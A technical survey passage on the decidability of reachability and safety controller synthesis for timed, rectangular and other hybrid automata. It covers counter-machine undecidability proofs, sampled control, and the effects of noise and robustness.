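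The same encoding shows why no exact partition can divide the states into finitely many regions. Clock values of 0.25 and 0.125 represent the counter values 3 and 4. After three decrements, the clock values are 2 and 1, and the guard c = 2 tells them apart. Enough decrements will distinguish any two different counter values in this way, so an exact partition would need a separate region for each of infinitely many values. In *Automatic Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Hybrid Automata*, Benerecetti, Faella and Minopoli (2011) conclude from the undecidability result that no exact finite model exists for such automata in general. The argument assumes infinitely precise values and leaves open whether the result holds under noise.

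A time limit does not always help either. In Theorem 4.1 each round takes 4 time units, so a long computation takes a long time. *On Reachability for Hybrid Automata over Bounded Time* (2011) proves that reachability within a single time unit is undecidable for rectangular automata that allow both positive and negative rates, even if every rate is a fixed number in each location. The proof again simulates a two-counter machine, but after i steps it stores a counter value v as

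x = 1/4^(i + v).

After three steps, for example, a counter at 2 is stored as 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024. The stored value shrinks at every step even if the counter does not change, and the steps get shorter quickly enough that infinitely many fit into one time unit.

### One clock that runs at the wrong speed

The two-rate variable violates initialisation, because its rate changes without a reset. Henzinger and colleagues also asked what happens if every variable keeps one rate forever but the variables may interact. Timed automata remain decidable when guards compare one clock with another. Their Theorems 4.2 and 4.3 show that a single variable with a different constant rate changes this:

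- Theorem 4.2 allows an edge to copy the value of one variable into another. Reachability is then undecidable for clocks plus one variable with any fixed rate other than one.
- Theorem 4.3 allows guards or invariants to compare two variables instead, as in a ≤ b. Reachability is undecidable for the same kinds of variables.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 replaces z with two variables, a clock z₁ and a variable z₂ with the other rate. The location records which of them represents z. Whenever z would change its rate, the automaton copies the value from one variable to the other. In the proof of Theorem 4.3, the automaton simulates this copying. It guesses when to reset the target variable and later tests whether the two variables are equal.

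Safety is already undecidable for a model with perfect clocks and a single clock that runs, say, one per cent fast, if guards may compare the fast clock with the others. Without such comparisons, the model is an initialised rectangular automaton, so safety is decidable.

Theorem 4.4 links the rates instead of the values. It uses three variables besides the clocks, and in every location their rates satisfy

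1 ≤ z₁′ ≤ z′ ≤ z₂′ ≤ 2.

This constraint never changes, yet the automaton can force z to run at rate 1 for a whole round. It resets z₂ at the start and requires z₂ = 4 at the end, 4 time units later. Since z₂ cannot run slower than 1, it must have run at exactly 1 throughout, and z cannot have run faster. Similarly, requiring z₁ = 8 at the end forces z to run at rate 2. The automaton again has a two-rate variable, so the original proof applies.

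Henzinger and colleagues' conclusion that initialised rectangular automata are a maximal decidable class holds for the relaxations they examined, but larger decidable classes exist. Miller, in *Decidability and Complexity Results for Timed Automata and Semi-linear Hybrid Automata*, obtains one by running simple components in parallel. Miller also uses two-counter machines to show that reachability is undecidable for timed automata whose guards may contain algebraic constants, such as √2. Every variable in these automata is a clock, but the constants need not have a common denominator, so a change of unit cannot always turn them all into whole numbers.

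### Results before 1995

Before Henzinger and colleagues presented their proof at a conference in 1995, researchers had found both decidable and undecidable cases near this boundary. In his 1992 doctoral thesis, Kārlis Čerāns showed that reachability is undecidable for timed automata with three stopwatches. He also showed this for automata with one memory cell, a variable that holds a constant value, if edges can copy values between variables. Alur, Henzinger and Vardi (1993) proved undecidability without copying, but they needed six memory cells. Also in 1993, Kesten and colleagues proved undecidability using two variables with three rates each.

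Several groups had found decision algorithms for timed automata with one stopwatch, but only under strong extra conditions. The general case was open until Theorem 4.1 settled it.

### From checking a system to controlling it

Theorem 4.1 is about reachability in an automaton without a controller. It carries over to controller synthesis because safety verification is a special case of safety control. *A Comparison of Control Problems for Timed and Hybrid Systems* (Cassez, Henzinger and Raskin, 2002) defines the safety control problem for systems whose transitions are labelled with the controller's actions, and notes that verification is the case with only one label.

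The automaton A for a machine M becomes a safety game when the environment controls all its edges and the controller can only wait. The acceptable set φ contains every state outside the halting location. An extra location in φ, which the environment can enter at any time and where nothing further happens, ensures that no run gets stuck. The controller has only one strategy, which is safe exactly if M never halts. An algorithm that decided whether a safe strategy exists would therefore solve the halting problem.

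Safety is still undecidable when the controller has real choices. If it must first choose between an action that leads straight to a bad state and one that starts A, it has a safe strategy exactly when A is safe, which again depends on whether M halts.

Running a machine confirms every case in which it halts, so the earlier argument about semi-decidable problems applies here too. It shows that no procedure can find a safe strategy in every case where one exists. Likewise, no algorithm can compute the winning set W or the most permissive strategy for every such game in a form that lets a program check whether the starting state is winning.

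Allowing richer dynamics does not make safety decidable. The equations z′ = 2 and z′ = 1 are differential equations, so a general hybrid automaton can contain a two-rate variable along with the clocks, guards and resets that the proof needs. An algorithm for all hybrid automata would have to work for automata of this kind too. The theorem applies to any special class of hybrid automata that does not exclude some part of the construction.

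For shields, Brorholt and colleagues trace the difficulty to one step of their 2023 method. After dividing the state space into cells, they need to know which cells the system can reach from a given cell under a given action, and this reachability problem is undecidable for general hybrid systems. The problem covers only a single control period, such as the 0.1 seconds in the ball game, but the result on bounded time shows that a short horizon does not make reachability decidable in general. Brorholt and colleagues therefore settled for approximate shields in UPPAAL Coshy.

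### What procedures can still do

Safety is easy to decide for some automata. For example, following the run of the automaton for Mitra's multiplication program shows that it reaches its halting location. For others, safety depends on an unsolved mathematical problem. A two-counter machine can check the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The corresponding automaton is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true.

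Symbolic execution, the standard procedure for such models, starts with the set of initial states and repeatedly adds all states that the automaton can reach by letting time pass or by taking an edge. If the set contains a bad state, the procedure stops and the automaton is unsafe. If a round adds nothing new and the set contains no bad state, the procedure stops and the automaton is safe. If neither happens, the procedure runs forever.

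This works only if each round is computable, as it is for linear hybrid automata, in which linear inequalities describe the guards, resets, invariants and possible rates. The resulting sets of states are finite unions of polyhedra, which a program can store and manipulate exactly. The model checker HyTech uses this method, and Henzinger and colleagues report that it verified a protocol that Philips used in audio equipment.

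Symbolic execution of the automata from the undecidability proof does little more than run the counter machine. In the version with rates 2 and 1, if the program forever alternates between adding one to C and subtracting one, the same states recur, so the procedure stops and proves the automaton safe. If the program only adds to C, the automaton is also safe, but every increment produces a new clock value, so the procedure never stops.

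The procedure can even fail to stop on a timed automaton, where the problem is decidable. Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two clocks, where one resets to 0 when it reaches 1 and the other grows without limit. Each round adds states with larger values of the second clock. They fix this by adding edges that let a variable jump from any value above the largest relevant constant to any other value above it. These values all satisfy the same guards, so the jumps do not change which locations the automaton can reach. With these edges and similar ones for very small values, symbolic execution stops on every initialised rectangular automaton.

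Similar procedures exist for control. Howard Wong-Toi proposed the first one for linear hybrid automata in 1997, and Benerecetti and colleagues later found an error in it. Each round must compute the states from which the system can drift into a losing set U without first passing through a set V, where the controller could act to keep it safe. Wong-Toi's method gives wrong results if V is not convex, for example if the controller can open a valve at two separate ranges of water level but not between them. Non-convex sets are likely to arise during the computation even when the original safe set is convex.

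Benerecetti and colleagues corrected the computation and proved that each round finishes. The procedure may still need infinitely many rounds, but if it stops, its answer is correct. They implemented it on top of PHAVer, another tool for linear hybrid automata, and suggested using such exact results to measure how much precision approximate tools lose.

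## Which versions of the control problem remain decidable

The automata in the undecidability proof can take an edge at any instant, such as 3.5 time units into a round. A digital controller usually cannot, because it reads its sensors and acts only at regular intervals. Whether an algorithm can find a safe strategy depends on what the controller observes and when it may act, and early papers made different assumptions about both. In 2002 Cassez and colleagues compared these assumptions and distinguished four versions of the safety control problem.

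### Four versions of the problem

In two of the versions, the controller continuously observes the plant (the system it controls) and can act at any instant. In the other two, it observes and acts only at sampling points, one control period apart.

| Version | When the controller may act | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Known switch conditions | at any instant | whether to take an edge or let time pass, but not for how long |
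| Unknown switch conditions | at any instant | which edge to take and how long to wait |
| Known period | every β time units, for a given β | which edge to take |
| Unknown period | every β time units | which edge to take, and β itself |

When the switch conditions are known, the designer has written every condition that could trigger a switch into the model, and the controller only enables or disables edges. If the controller lets time pass, the opponent chooses the delay, up to the limit set by the invariant. When the switch conditions are unknown, the controller may tighten the guards and invariants by adding linear inequalities. For example, a furnace might be impossible to control with a sensor that reports every multiple of 10 degrees, but controllable with one that reports every multiple of 5.

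Cassez and colleagues give a timed automaton for which these two versions have different outcomes. Its main location has the invariant x ≤ 200. The controller can reset x while x is below 100, but not during the first time unit of the run. The only other edge leads to a bad location. With known switch conditions, the controller loses because it has to let time pass at the start, and the opponent may let x reach 200. With unknown switch conditions, it can add the invariant x < 100 and reset x before it reaches 100. A controller with a period of 60 also succeeds, since it can reset x each time x reaches 60.

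The next table shows which problems an algorithm can solve. Cassez and colleagues took the first three columns from earlier work and proved the results in the last column.

| Automata | Known switch conditions | Unknown switch conditions | Known period | Unknown period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed | decidable | decidable | decidable | undecidable |
| Initialised rectangular | decidable | undecidable | decidable | undecidable |
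| General rectangular | undecidable | undecidable | decidable* | undecidable |

*If every variable is bounded or never decreases.

### Acting at any instant

For timed automata, the game iteration over regions already solves the control problem with unknown switch conditions, because the controller in that game chooses its own delays. For general rectangular automata, the theorem about one variable with two rates rules out an algorithm for this problem.

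For initialised rectangular automata, which lie in between, *Rectangular hybrid games* (Henzinger, Horowitz and Majumdar, 1999) shows how to compute the winning states and a winning strategy when the switch conditions are known. Regions are not enough for these automata. Suppose x rises at a rate between 1 and 2 while y is a clock. The opponent can make x reach 4 before y does if (4 − x)/2 < 4 − y, and cannot prevent it if 4 − x < 4 − y. The boundaries of these two sets of states have different slopes, and repeated steps along lines of both slopes can cut the state space into infinitely many pieces. A coarser grouping, which puts two states together if the players can force the same sequences of observations from both, produces finitely many groups.

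The problem becomes undecidable if the controller may also choose how long to wait. The interval rates cause this, because initialised turn-based games with fixed rates can be turned into timed games, which are decidable, using the translation by Dima and colleagues.

### A controller that must act ever faster

A "decidable" entry in the first two columns does not guarantee a strategy that software could carry out. Cassez and colleagues show this using a timed automaton with three clocks and the following loop.

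| From | Guard | Reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | x = 1 | x := 0 | Q |
| Q | y = 1 | z := 0 | R |
| R | z > 0 | y := 0 | P |

Other edges lead to a bad location, and a run that cannot continue round the loop eventually has to take one of them.

Suppose the automaton enters P with y = 0 and some value of x below 1. It stays in P for 1 − x time units, until the first guard holds, and then resets x. It stays in Q until y reaches 1, by which time x has returned to its old value. The guard z > 0 then forces the controller to wait in R for some time w > 0. When the automaton re-enters P, y is 0 again but x has grown by w.

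If x is above 1 on entering P, the guard x = 1 can never hold and the controller has lost. Starting from x = x₀, the waits in R must therefore satisfy

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ < 1 − x₀ for every n.

An exact controller can achieve this. If x₀ = 0, it can wait for 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, so that x is 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on when the automaton returns to P. Each loop takes more than one time unit, so this strategy does not stop time. The loop also resets y and requires y to reach 1, so it meets the condition Asarin and colleagues use to rule out stopping time. A limit on actions per time unit would not exclude the strategy either, because it takes only three actions per loop.

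A controller with a fixed period β has to wait in R for at least β, so x grows by at least β in every loop. Cassez and colleagues start the count at x = β and find that the controller has lost after n loops, where n is the smallest whole number with

nβ > 1 − β.

For β = 0.1, nine loops bring x to exactly 1 and the tenth brings it to 1.1, so n = 10. Each loop takes 1.1 time units, so the controller fails after 11 time units. With a period of 0.01 the controller fails after 100 loops, and with 0.001 after 1,000. If 1 is not a multiple of the period, the controller fails in the first loop, because no sampling point falls at y = 1.

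A designer could rule out such strategies by requiring a minimum time ε between actions. Cassez and colleagues argue that this turns the problem into a discrete-time one with ε as its time unit.

### Searching for a period that works

In practice an engineer may be free to choose the period. For a timed automaton and any given period, an algorithm can decide whether a safe strategy exists. A program can therefore test one rational period after another, and it will find one that works if there is one. If there is none, as with the automaton above, it will search forever. Cassez and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a working period exists, even for timed automata.

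Their proof again simulates a two-counter machine, but the automaton has no information about the length of the period. It stores a counter as the difference between two clocks, x and y, measured in periods (ticks). Suppose one time unit contains 10.5 ticks. A clock that starts at 0 passes one time unit on its 11th tick, when the automaton resets it, so it cycles through the values 0 to 10 ticks. The counter's value is x − y, or x − y + 11 if x < y.

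| Operation | x and y before (ticks) | After one tick | Reset | x and y at the end | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep 3 | 10, 7 | 11, 8 | x | 0, 8 | 3 |
| add 1 to 3 | 3, 0 | 4, 1 | y | 4, 0 | 4 |
| subtract 1 from 3 | 0, 8 | 1, 9 | x | 0, 9 | 2 |

The counter is zero if both clocks pass 1 on the same tick. All of this requires only guards such as x < 1 and x > 1, so the same automaton works for different periods. The period determines only how large a number the automaton can store. With 10.5 ticks per time unit the limit is 10, and a shorter period raises the limit. If a counter exceeds the limit, the automaton moves to an overflow location.

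Suppose the machine also counts its steps, which is possible because one counter can hold several numbers, and suppose the overflow location is the bad one. If the machine halts, its counters never exceed some maximum, so the automaton is safe with any sufficiently short period for which no tick falls exactly on 1. If the machine runs forever, the step count eventually exceeds the limit, whatever the period. A safe period therefore exists if and only if the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine for every machine.

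### Why a fixed period helps

Fixing the period removes the difficulty with rates that change without a reset. Henzinger and Kopke proved that rectangular automata then have finitely many classes of equivalent states, even if they are not initialised.

The proof takes the period as the unit of time and scales the variables so that all constants are whole numbers. Let k be the largest of these constants, ignoring signs. Two values of a variable are equivalent if they are the same whole number, lie strictly between the same two neighbouring whole numbers, are both above k, or are both below −k. This gives 2k + 1 single points, 2k intervals between them and two outer intervals, which makes 4k + 3 classes per variable. An automaton with n variables and L locations therefore has

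L · (4k + 3)ⁿ

classes of states.

*Verification and Control for Probabilistic Hybrid Automata with Finite Bisimulations* (Sproston, 2019) illustrates this with a faulty thermostat. The temperature rises by 1 to 2 degrees per time unit when the heater is on and falls by 1 to 2 degrees when it is off, and no edge resets the temperature. With the heater on, a temperature of 20.2 degrees rises to between 21.2 and 22.2 after one period, and a temperature of 20.7 rises to between 21.7 and 22.7. In both cases the opponent can choose a temperature between 21 and 22, exactly 22, or between 22 and 23. The same holds for every starting temperature strictly between 20 and 21, so the controller gains nothing by distinguishing them.

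For timed automata, regions also have to record the order of the clocks' fractional parts, because the automaton can act the moment one clock reaches a whole number. A sampling controller cannot act until the period ends, so this order does not matter. The earlier undecidability proof also fails under this restriction, because it relies on taking edges at different moments within a time unit to tell stored values apart.

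Sproston's thermostat has four locations and two variables, the temperature and a timer, and its largest constant is 30, so the formula gives 4 · 123² = 60,516 classes. A program can solve the safety game on these classes by repeatedly removing losing ones, as in a timed game. This takes exponential time in the worst case, and Henzinger and Kopke showed that the problem is EXPTIME-hard. The thermostat also has a random fault in which, with probability 1/10, the heater comes on with its temperature sensor temporarily not working. Sproston proved that the same classes are enough to decide whether a controller can satisfy a requirement with at least a given probability.

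**Bounded variables.** Cassez and colleagues list general rectangular automata as decidable without a further condition, but Sproston, restating the result, requires every variable to be bounded or never to decrease. Without this condition, values above k are not all equivalent. With k = 30, for example, 30.5 and 100 are both above k, but if the variable falls by 1 in the next period, only the first value drops below 30. The problem also becomes undecidable, because two unbounded variables that can each change by +1, 0 or −1 in each period can simulate a two-counter machine. Each variable acts as a counter, and a guard can test whether it is zero.

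Cassez and colleagues define a run with a fixed period as containing the states at the sampling points but not those in between. A water level that rises above its limit and falls back within one period would therefore not count as a violation. To rule this out, a designer has to leave a margin in the safety requirement at least as large as the most the variable can change between sampling points.

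Real sensors and actuators also respond late. In *Lazy Rectangular Hybrid Automata*, Agrawal and Thiagarajan allow a bounded delay in observing the variables and in changing their rates. They show that an algorithm can still analyse the discrete-time behaviour of these automata, even if the variables are not reset.

### When the variables depend on one another

The argument about classes relies on each variable moving independently within its own interval. *Minkowski Games* (Le Roux, Pauly and Raskin, 2018) studies games without this independence. In each round of the simplest version, the controller picks a shape from a finite list, and the opponent moves the current point by a vector of its choice from that shape. The controller must keep the point inside a safe set.

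With Henzinger and Kopke's construction, an algorithm can compute the winning states when all shapes and the safe set are finite unions of boxes with rational sides. The problem is undecidable if they are polytopes, meaning bounded sets described by linear inequalities.

The proof uses shapes that link two coordinates. One is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1), which lets the opponent move the point from (0, 1/4) to (t, 1/4 − t) for some t. The controller wins immediately if the first coordinate is neither zero nor equal to the second. The opponent therefore has to choose t = 1/8, giving (1/8, 1/8), or t = 0, after which the controller can repeat the move and stay safe. Another shape then allows the opponent to reduce only the first coordinate, and the same rule forces it back to zero. The point ends at (0, 1/8). Halving the second coordinate in this way adds one to a counter stored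 as a power of 1/2.

For some systems, fixing the period makes the problem harder. In a bounded-rate multi-mode system, the controller can switch freely between finitely many modes, each with a set of possible rates. Safety control is decidable when these sets are polytopes and the controller may choose arbitrarily short delays. Le Roux and colleagues found that it is undecidable with a fixed period.

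They also note that discrete-time control is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, whose constraints can link several variables. The exact methods available for these automata, such as the one by Benerecetti and colleagues, are semi-algorithms, which may never stop. Cassez and colleagues point out that semi-algorithms can still be used even though the unknown-period problem is undecidable.

### Curved trajectories with strong resets

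Another way to obtain an algorithm is to restrict the jumps. In an o-minimal hybrid automaton, the variables may follow complicated curves, but each jump gives them new values that do not depend on the old ones. The curves, guards and resets must be described in an o-minimal mathematical language, which means that every set of real numbers it can define is a finite union of intervals and single points. This excludes an endlessly oscillating sine curve, for example, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

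These restrictions leave finitely many classes of states. *Specifications for decidable hybrid games* (Vladimerou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2012) uses this to solve o-minimal games and a related class, STORMED games. In STORMED games, jumps may preserve more information, but the flows and resets must satisfy monotonicity conditions. In both classes, the controller may choose when to act.

The result provides an algorithm only if another algorithm can decide which statements in the chosen language are true. Such an algorithm exists for statements about real numbers that use only addition, multiplication and comparison. These statements can describe polynomial curves, such as the path of a falling ball between bounces, but not the thermostat's cooling curve, 20e^(−0.1t), which requires the exponential function. The bouncing ball as a whole is not an o-minimal automaton, because its speed after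 a bounce depends on its speed before.

Adding costs can again change whether the control problem is decidable. Vladimerou and colleagues report that finding a minimum-cost way to reach a goal is undecidable for priced timed automata but decidable for o-minimal automata when the underlying language is decidable.

### Partial observation and more complex requirements

All four versions assume that the controller knows the exact state whenever it observes the plant. Bouyer and Chevalier report in *On the Control of Timed and Hybrid Systems* that even safety control of timed automata is undecidable if the controller can observe only part of the state. It becomes decidable if the designer fixes in advance how many clocks the controller has and which constants it may compare them with.

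Decidability also depends on how the designer states the requirement. *One-clock synthesis problems* (Lasota, Lehaut and colleagues, January 2026) proves that several synthesis problems are undecidable even when a timed automaton with a single clock specifies the winning condition. This does not contradict the "decidable" entries for timed automata in the table above, which concern a different question.

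In one such game, a player called Timer chooses a symbol and a delay in each round, and a player called Monitor replies with a symbol. A non-deterministic timed automaton then determines the winner from the whole infinite sequence. The winning condition might be, for example, that two events occur exactly one time unit apart. An automaton with one clock can check this by guessing the first event, resetting its clock and waiting for the second. The players do not know which guess will be right, and any number of events in the last time unit may still matter. In a safety game, by contrast, the controller can choose its move from the current location and clock values alone.

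Lasota and colleagues studied eight problems and showed that all of them are undecidable. The problems differ in which player's winning condition the automaton describes, which player needs a strategy, and whether the strategy must have finite memory. Earlier work had proved undecidability for one of them with two clocks but left the one-clock case open. Bouyer and Chevalier report that the control problem is decidable in doubly exponential time if the automaton for the requirement is deterministic, meaning that each input allows at most one run.

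### Fixing the period first

The table suggests that a designer who wants an exact answer should choose the control period before looking for a strategy. If the variables have interval rates and stay within bounds, an algorithm can then either compute a safe strategy or prove that none exists for that period. If none exists, the designer can try a shorter period, but repeated failures do not prove that every period will fail.

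A short period also increases the number of classes. Suppose the thermostat's temperature stays between 18 and 20 degrees while it falls by 1.8 to 2 degrees per time unit. With a period of 0.1, it falls by 0.18 to 0.2 degrees between decisions. Measuring temperature in units of 0.02 degrees makes all these numbers whole. The largest constant is then 1,000, and the temperature alone has 4,003 classes.

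The interval in this example comes from the differential equation x′ = −0.1x, which gives rates between −2 and −1.8 for temperatures between 18 and 20. Henzinger and Majumdar note in *Symbolic Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* that rectangular automata can approximate nonlinear dynamics as closely as desired. For instance, splitting the location at 19 degrees narrows the interval to between −1.9 and −1.8 in the lower half. Since the rectangular model includes every behaviour of the original, a strategy that is safe for the model is also safe for the original at the sampling points. The original may still have a safe strategy if the model has none, because the model allows behaviours that the differential equation does not.

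Fixing the period therefore does not give exact answers for general differential equations. The bouncing ball has a fixed period of 0.1 seconds, but its height changes at a rate equal to its velocity, so the two variables are not independent. Two states in the same box of heights and velocities can lead to different sets of boxes one period later, and for more complicated equations it may be impossible even to compute those sets exactly.

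## Whether noise and finite precision remove the undecidability

The proof by Henzinger and colleagues stores large counter values as extremely small clock values, which no physical clock is precise enough to hold. The undecidability may therefore come from an unrealistic model. *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* (Asarin and Bouajjani, 2001) describes this idea as a folklore conjecture, which holds that undecidability arises only in systems sensitive to tiny disturbances and that real systems are not this sensitive. Whether the conjecture holds depends on how noise enters the model and what the algorithm may answer in borderline cases.

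### Safety with a margin for noise

Asarin and Bouajjani add noise to a system's movement. If the system would move from x to f(x) in one step, with noise ε it may move to any point within ε of f(x). Noise only adds behaviours, so it can make a safe system unsafe but not the reverse. They call a system robust if every state that is unreachable without noise stays unreachable with some positive amount of noise.

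Automata that simulate counter machines can be sensitive to small amounts of noise. With rates 2 and 1, the clock values that encode counts of 10 and 11 differ by less than 0.001. Noise of 0.001 per step can turn one into the other, so a machine that should run forever may halt. With less noise, the same error can still occur at larger counts.

Reachability is decidable for robust systems, using two searches. One looks for an exact run to the bad state. The other divides the bounded state space into cubes with side δ and draws an edge from one cube to another if the system can move from some point in the first cube to within δ of the second. The resulting finite graph includes everything the system can do with noise δ, and noise of Cδ, for some fixed constant C, is enough to produce every path in the graph. So if the bad state is unreachable with some positive noise, it is also unreachable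 in the graph once δ is small enough. The second search tries smaller and smaller values of δ until the graph has no path to the bad state, which means that one of the two searches always stops. Asarin and Bouajjani prove this for two simpler kinds of system and state that the same method works for linear hybrid automata.

Fränzle (1999), in *Analysis of hybrid systems*, had already found a procedure that proves safety for linear and polynomial hybrid systems and can fail only if safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Fränzle also showed that safety becomes fully decidable if one ignores low-probability effects of noise.

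Arbitrarily small noise does not by itself make the problem decidable. Asarin and Bouajjani show this by adding a height to a system that simulates a computer. The height starts at 2, and only noise can change it. If the height falls to 1, the system jumps to a target state, but if the computer halts first, the system stops without reaching the target. With noise ε, the height can drift down by almost ε per step, so it needs about 1/ε steps to reach 1. If the computer runs forever, the system can reach the target with any positive noise, but if the computer halts, sufficiently small noise cannot lower the height to 1 in time. An algorithm that could decide whether the target is reachable with arbitrarily small noise would therefore solve the halting problem.

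A search can confirm every case in which a noise-free system can reach a bad state, but under arbitrarily small noise it can instead confirm every case in which some noise level leaves that state unreachable.

### Answers within a chosen margin

Another approach keeps the exact model but lets the algorithm be imprecise. *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) covers statements about real numbers in which every variable ranges over a bounded interval. The statements may use any function that a computer can approximate to arbitrary precision, including sines, exponentials and the solutions of most ordinary differential equations.

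Suppose an empty tank fills at 2 centimetres per second for at most 5 seconds and overflows if the water rises above level L. It can overflow if

there is a t between 0 and 5 such that 2t − L > 0.

The δ-weakening of this statement replaces 0 on the right with −δ, which makes the statement slightly easier to satisfy. A δ-decision algorithm always stops and returns either "safe", which means the original statement is false, or "δ-unsafe", which means the weakened statement is true. When the original statement is false and the weakened one is true, the algorithm may return either answer. For δ = 0.1, the possible answers are as follows.

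| Overflow level L | Can the tank overflow? | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | yes | δ-unsafe |
| 10 | no | safe or δ-unsafe |
| 10.05 | no | safe or δ-unsafe |
| 10.2 | no | safe |

A "safe" answer is always correct, but a "δ-unsafe" answer may be a false alarm. Choosing δ = 0.01 resolves the case L = 10.05, but for L = 10 both answers remain correct no matter how small δ is.

*δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and colleagues, 2014) applies this to hybrid automata by weakening every condition in the model. In its example, a ball with air resistance bounces when its height is exactly 0. In the weakened model, the ball may bounce anywhere within δ of the ground, and its new velocity may be off by up to δ. Since the weakened automaton includes every run of the original, a proof that the weakened automaton is safe also proves that the original is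 safe.

They argue that a δ-unsafe system should count as unsafe anyway, because no physical system can avoid slight perturbations. This is reasonable if δ matches the real noise, but the definition does not ensure that, because it changes formulas rather than physical quantities. For example, writing the tank's condition as 1000(2t − L) > 0 leaves its meaning the same but makes the margin a thousand times smaller, so a designer has to choose the units and δ together.

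The dReach tool limits the number of jumps and the time between them. Exact reachability is still undecidable within these limits, but the δ-version is decidable for almost any realistic differential equation. If dReach finds the ball safe for 20 bounces, it may still fail on the 21st.

*ProbReach* (Shmarov and Zuliani, 2014) extends the method to systems that start in a random state. It computes an interval, as narrow as the user wants, that is guaranteed to contain the probability of reaching the unsafe region.

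### Stopping on every robust instance

An instance of a problem is robust if its answer stays the same under sufficiently small perturbations. A problem is quasi-decidable if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and stops on every robust instance, though it may run forever on others. Stefan Ratschan proved in 2014 that safety is quasi-decidable for nonlinear hybrid systems, according to *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026).

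In the tank example, such an algorithm must return "safe" for L = 10.05, and the user does not have to choose a δ. For L = 10, it may never stop, whereas a δ-decision algorithm stops but may raise a false alarm.

Repeated δ-decisions are enough to build a quasi-decision algorithm for statements like the one about the tank. A program runs the δ-decision algorithm with δ = 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on. Each time, it also runs a second version, which returns either "the original statement is true" or "a slightly strengthened statement is false". If L is above 10, the first version eventually returns "safe". If L is below 10, the second eventually confirms that the tank can overflow. The program can run forever only if L = 10.

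Users cannot generally check in advance whether their system is robust. Gao and colleagues proved in 2012 that, under their definition, robustness is undecidable for every class of statements whose truth is undecidable. If a quasi-decision algorithm has run for a week, users may be unable to tell whether it is stuck on a borderline case or needs more time.

### How a counter machine survives small errors

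The results so far support the conjecture for systems with a margin. Henzinger and Raskin (2000), in *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems*, show that other ways of making a model less precise leave reachability undecidable. They consider two:

- In the first, a run counts only if it belongs to a tube, a set of runs that also contains all sufficiently similar runs. Two runs are similar if the same events happen in the same order at nearly the same times. The automaton must accept the runs in the tube or runs arbitrarily close to them. A location that it can enter only when a clock is exactly 1 is therefore not robustly reachable.
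- In the second, every guard, reset and rate in a rectangular automaton is an open interval, such as 1 < x < 2. The automaton can never test for equality or run a variable at an exact rate.

The old encoding needs exact clock values, so Henzinger and Raskin replace it. In each round, a marker event is followed by two more events, and their delays after the marker represent the counter. For a counter at zero, both delays must be between 1/2 and 1. To add one, both delays in the next round must fall strictly between half the first old delay and half the second. To subtract one, they must fall strictly between twice the first old delay and twice the second. The table gives an example.

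| Operation | Allowed delays | Delays chosen | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0 |
| add 1 | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.32 and 0.44 | 1 |
| add 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.17 and 0.21 | 2 |
| subtract 1 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.35 and 0.41 | 1 |

A counter at 1 always has delays between 1/4 and 1/2, and a counter at 2 has delays between 1/8 and 1/4, so different values cannot be confused.

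The automaton can enforce these limits without exact measurements. When it adds one, a variable rises above the first old delay, then falls at a rate of less than 2. The variable must be below zero when the first new event happens, so that event comes after more than half the old delay. Another variable enforces the upper limit by starting below the second old delay and falling faster than 2.

The tolerance for timing errors shrinks in every round but remains positive, because every open interval contains a smaller one. If the machine halts, it does so after finitely many rounds, so all event times could shift by up to some positive ε without invalidating the run. The halting location is therefore robustly reachable if the machine halts and unreachable if it doesn't. The tolerance depends on how long the machine runs, which no algorithm can compute in advance.

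Finite precision helps more when it is fixed beforehand. Henzinger and Raskin distinguish their kind of fuzziness, which requires only that some positive tolerance exists, from discretisation, which fixes the precision in advance. The decidable control problem with a known period is a case of discretisation.

This is consistent with Asarin and Bouajjani, who remark that a small difference in definitions changes the result drastically. With tubes, imprecision removes bad runs that depend on perfect timing, whereas noise in the dynamics adds bad runs that the exact system does not have. The second definition is more useful to a designer worried about safety, since real disturbances can cause failures that the exact model lacks. But the result on open intervals shows that safety can remain undecidable even for models without equalities.

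Timed automata are easier to analyze. Robust reachability is decidable for them, and Asarin and Bouajjani report that Anuj Puri showed the same for reachability under arbitrarily small noise.

### Every true robust reachability statement has a proof

In 2026, Abou El Wafa and Platzer obtained a positive result without adding noise or choosing a margin. They used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for hybrid systems with polynomial differential equations. The formula ⟨α⟩φ means that some run of the program α ends in a state where φ holds, and [α]φ means that every run does. An asterisk after a program means that the program may repeat any number of times.

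They restrict which inequalities a formula may contain. In positive positions, under an even number of negations, inequalities must be strict (< or >). In negative positions, under an odd number, they must be weak (≤ or ≥). An example based on one in Abou El Wafa and Platzer's conference slides is

0 ≤ h ≤ 1,000 → ⟨(control; flight)*⟩ (9,000 < h < 10,000),

which means that an aeroplane at any altitude h up to 1,000 metres can reach an altitude between 9,000 and 10,000. "If A, then B" is equivalent to "not A, or B", so the condition on the left is in a negative position and has weak inequalities. The target is in a positive position and has strict ones. Tests in the control program must be strict as well, so it cannot test whether h = 5, but it can test whether 4.9 < h < 5.1.

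The rule ensures that each formula describes an open set of states, so a formula that is true in one state is also true in all sufficiently close states. A target of h ≥ 9,000 would break this if the aeroplane could only just reach 9,000 metres.

Abou El Wafa and Platzer also limit "for all" statements to bounded ranges, and they prove that every true reachability statement in the restricted language then has a formal proof. The main difficulty is that a program may need any number of repetitions. Suppose a program repeatedly doubles x until x > 1. Seven doublings are enough from any starting value with 0.01 ≤ x ≤ 1. No fixed number is enough for the range 0 < x ≤ 1, because x could start arbitrarily close to zero. More generally, the number of repetitions that works for one starting state also works for nearby ones. Finitely many such neighbourhoods cover a closed, bounded set of starting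 states, so the largest of their repetition counts is enough for the whole set.

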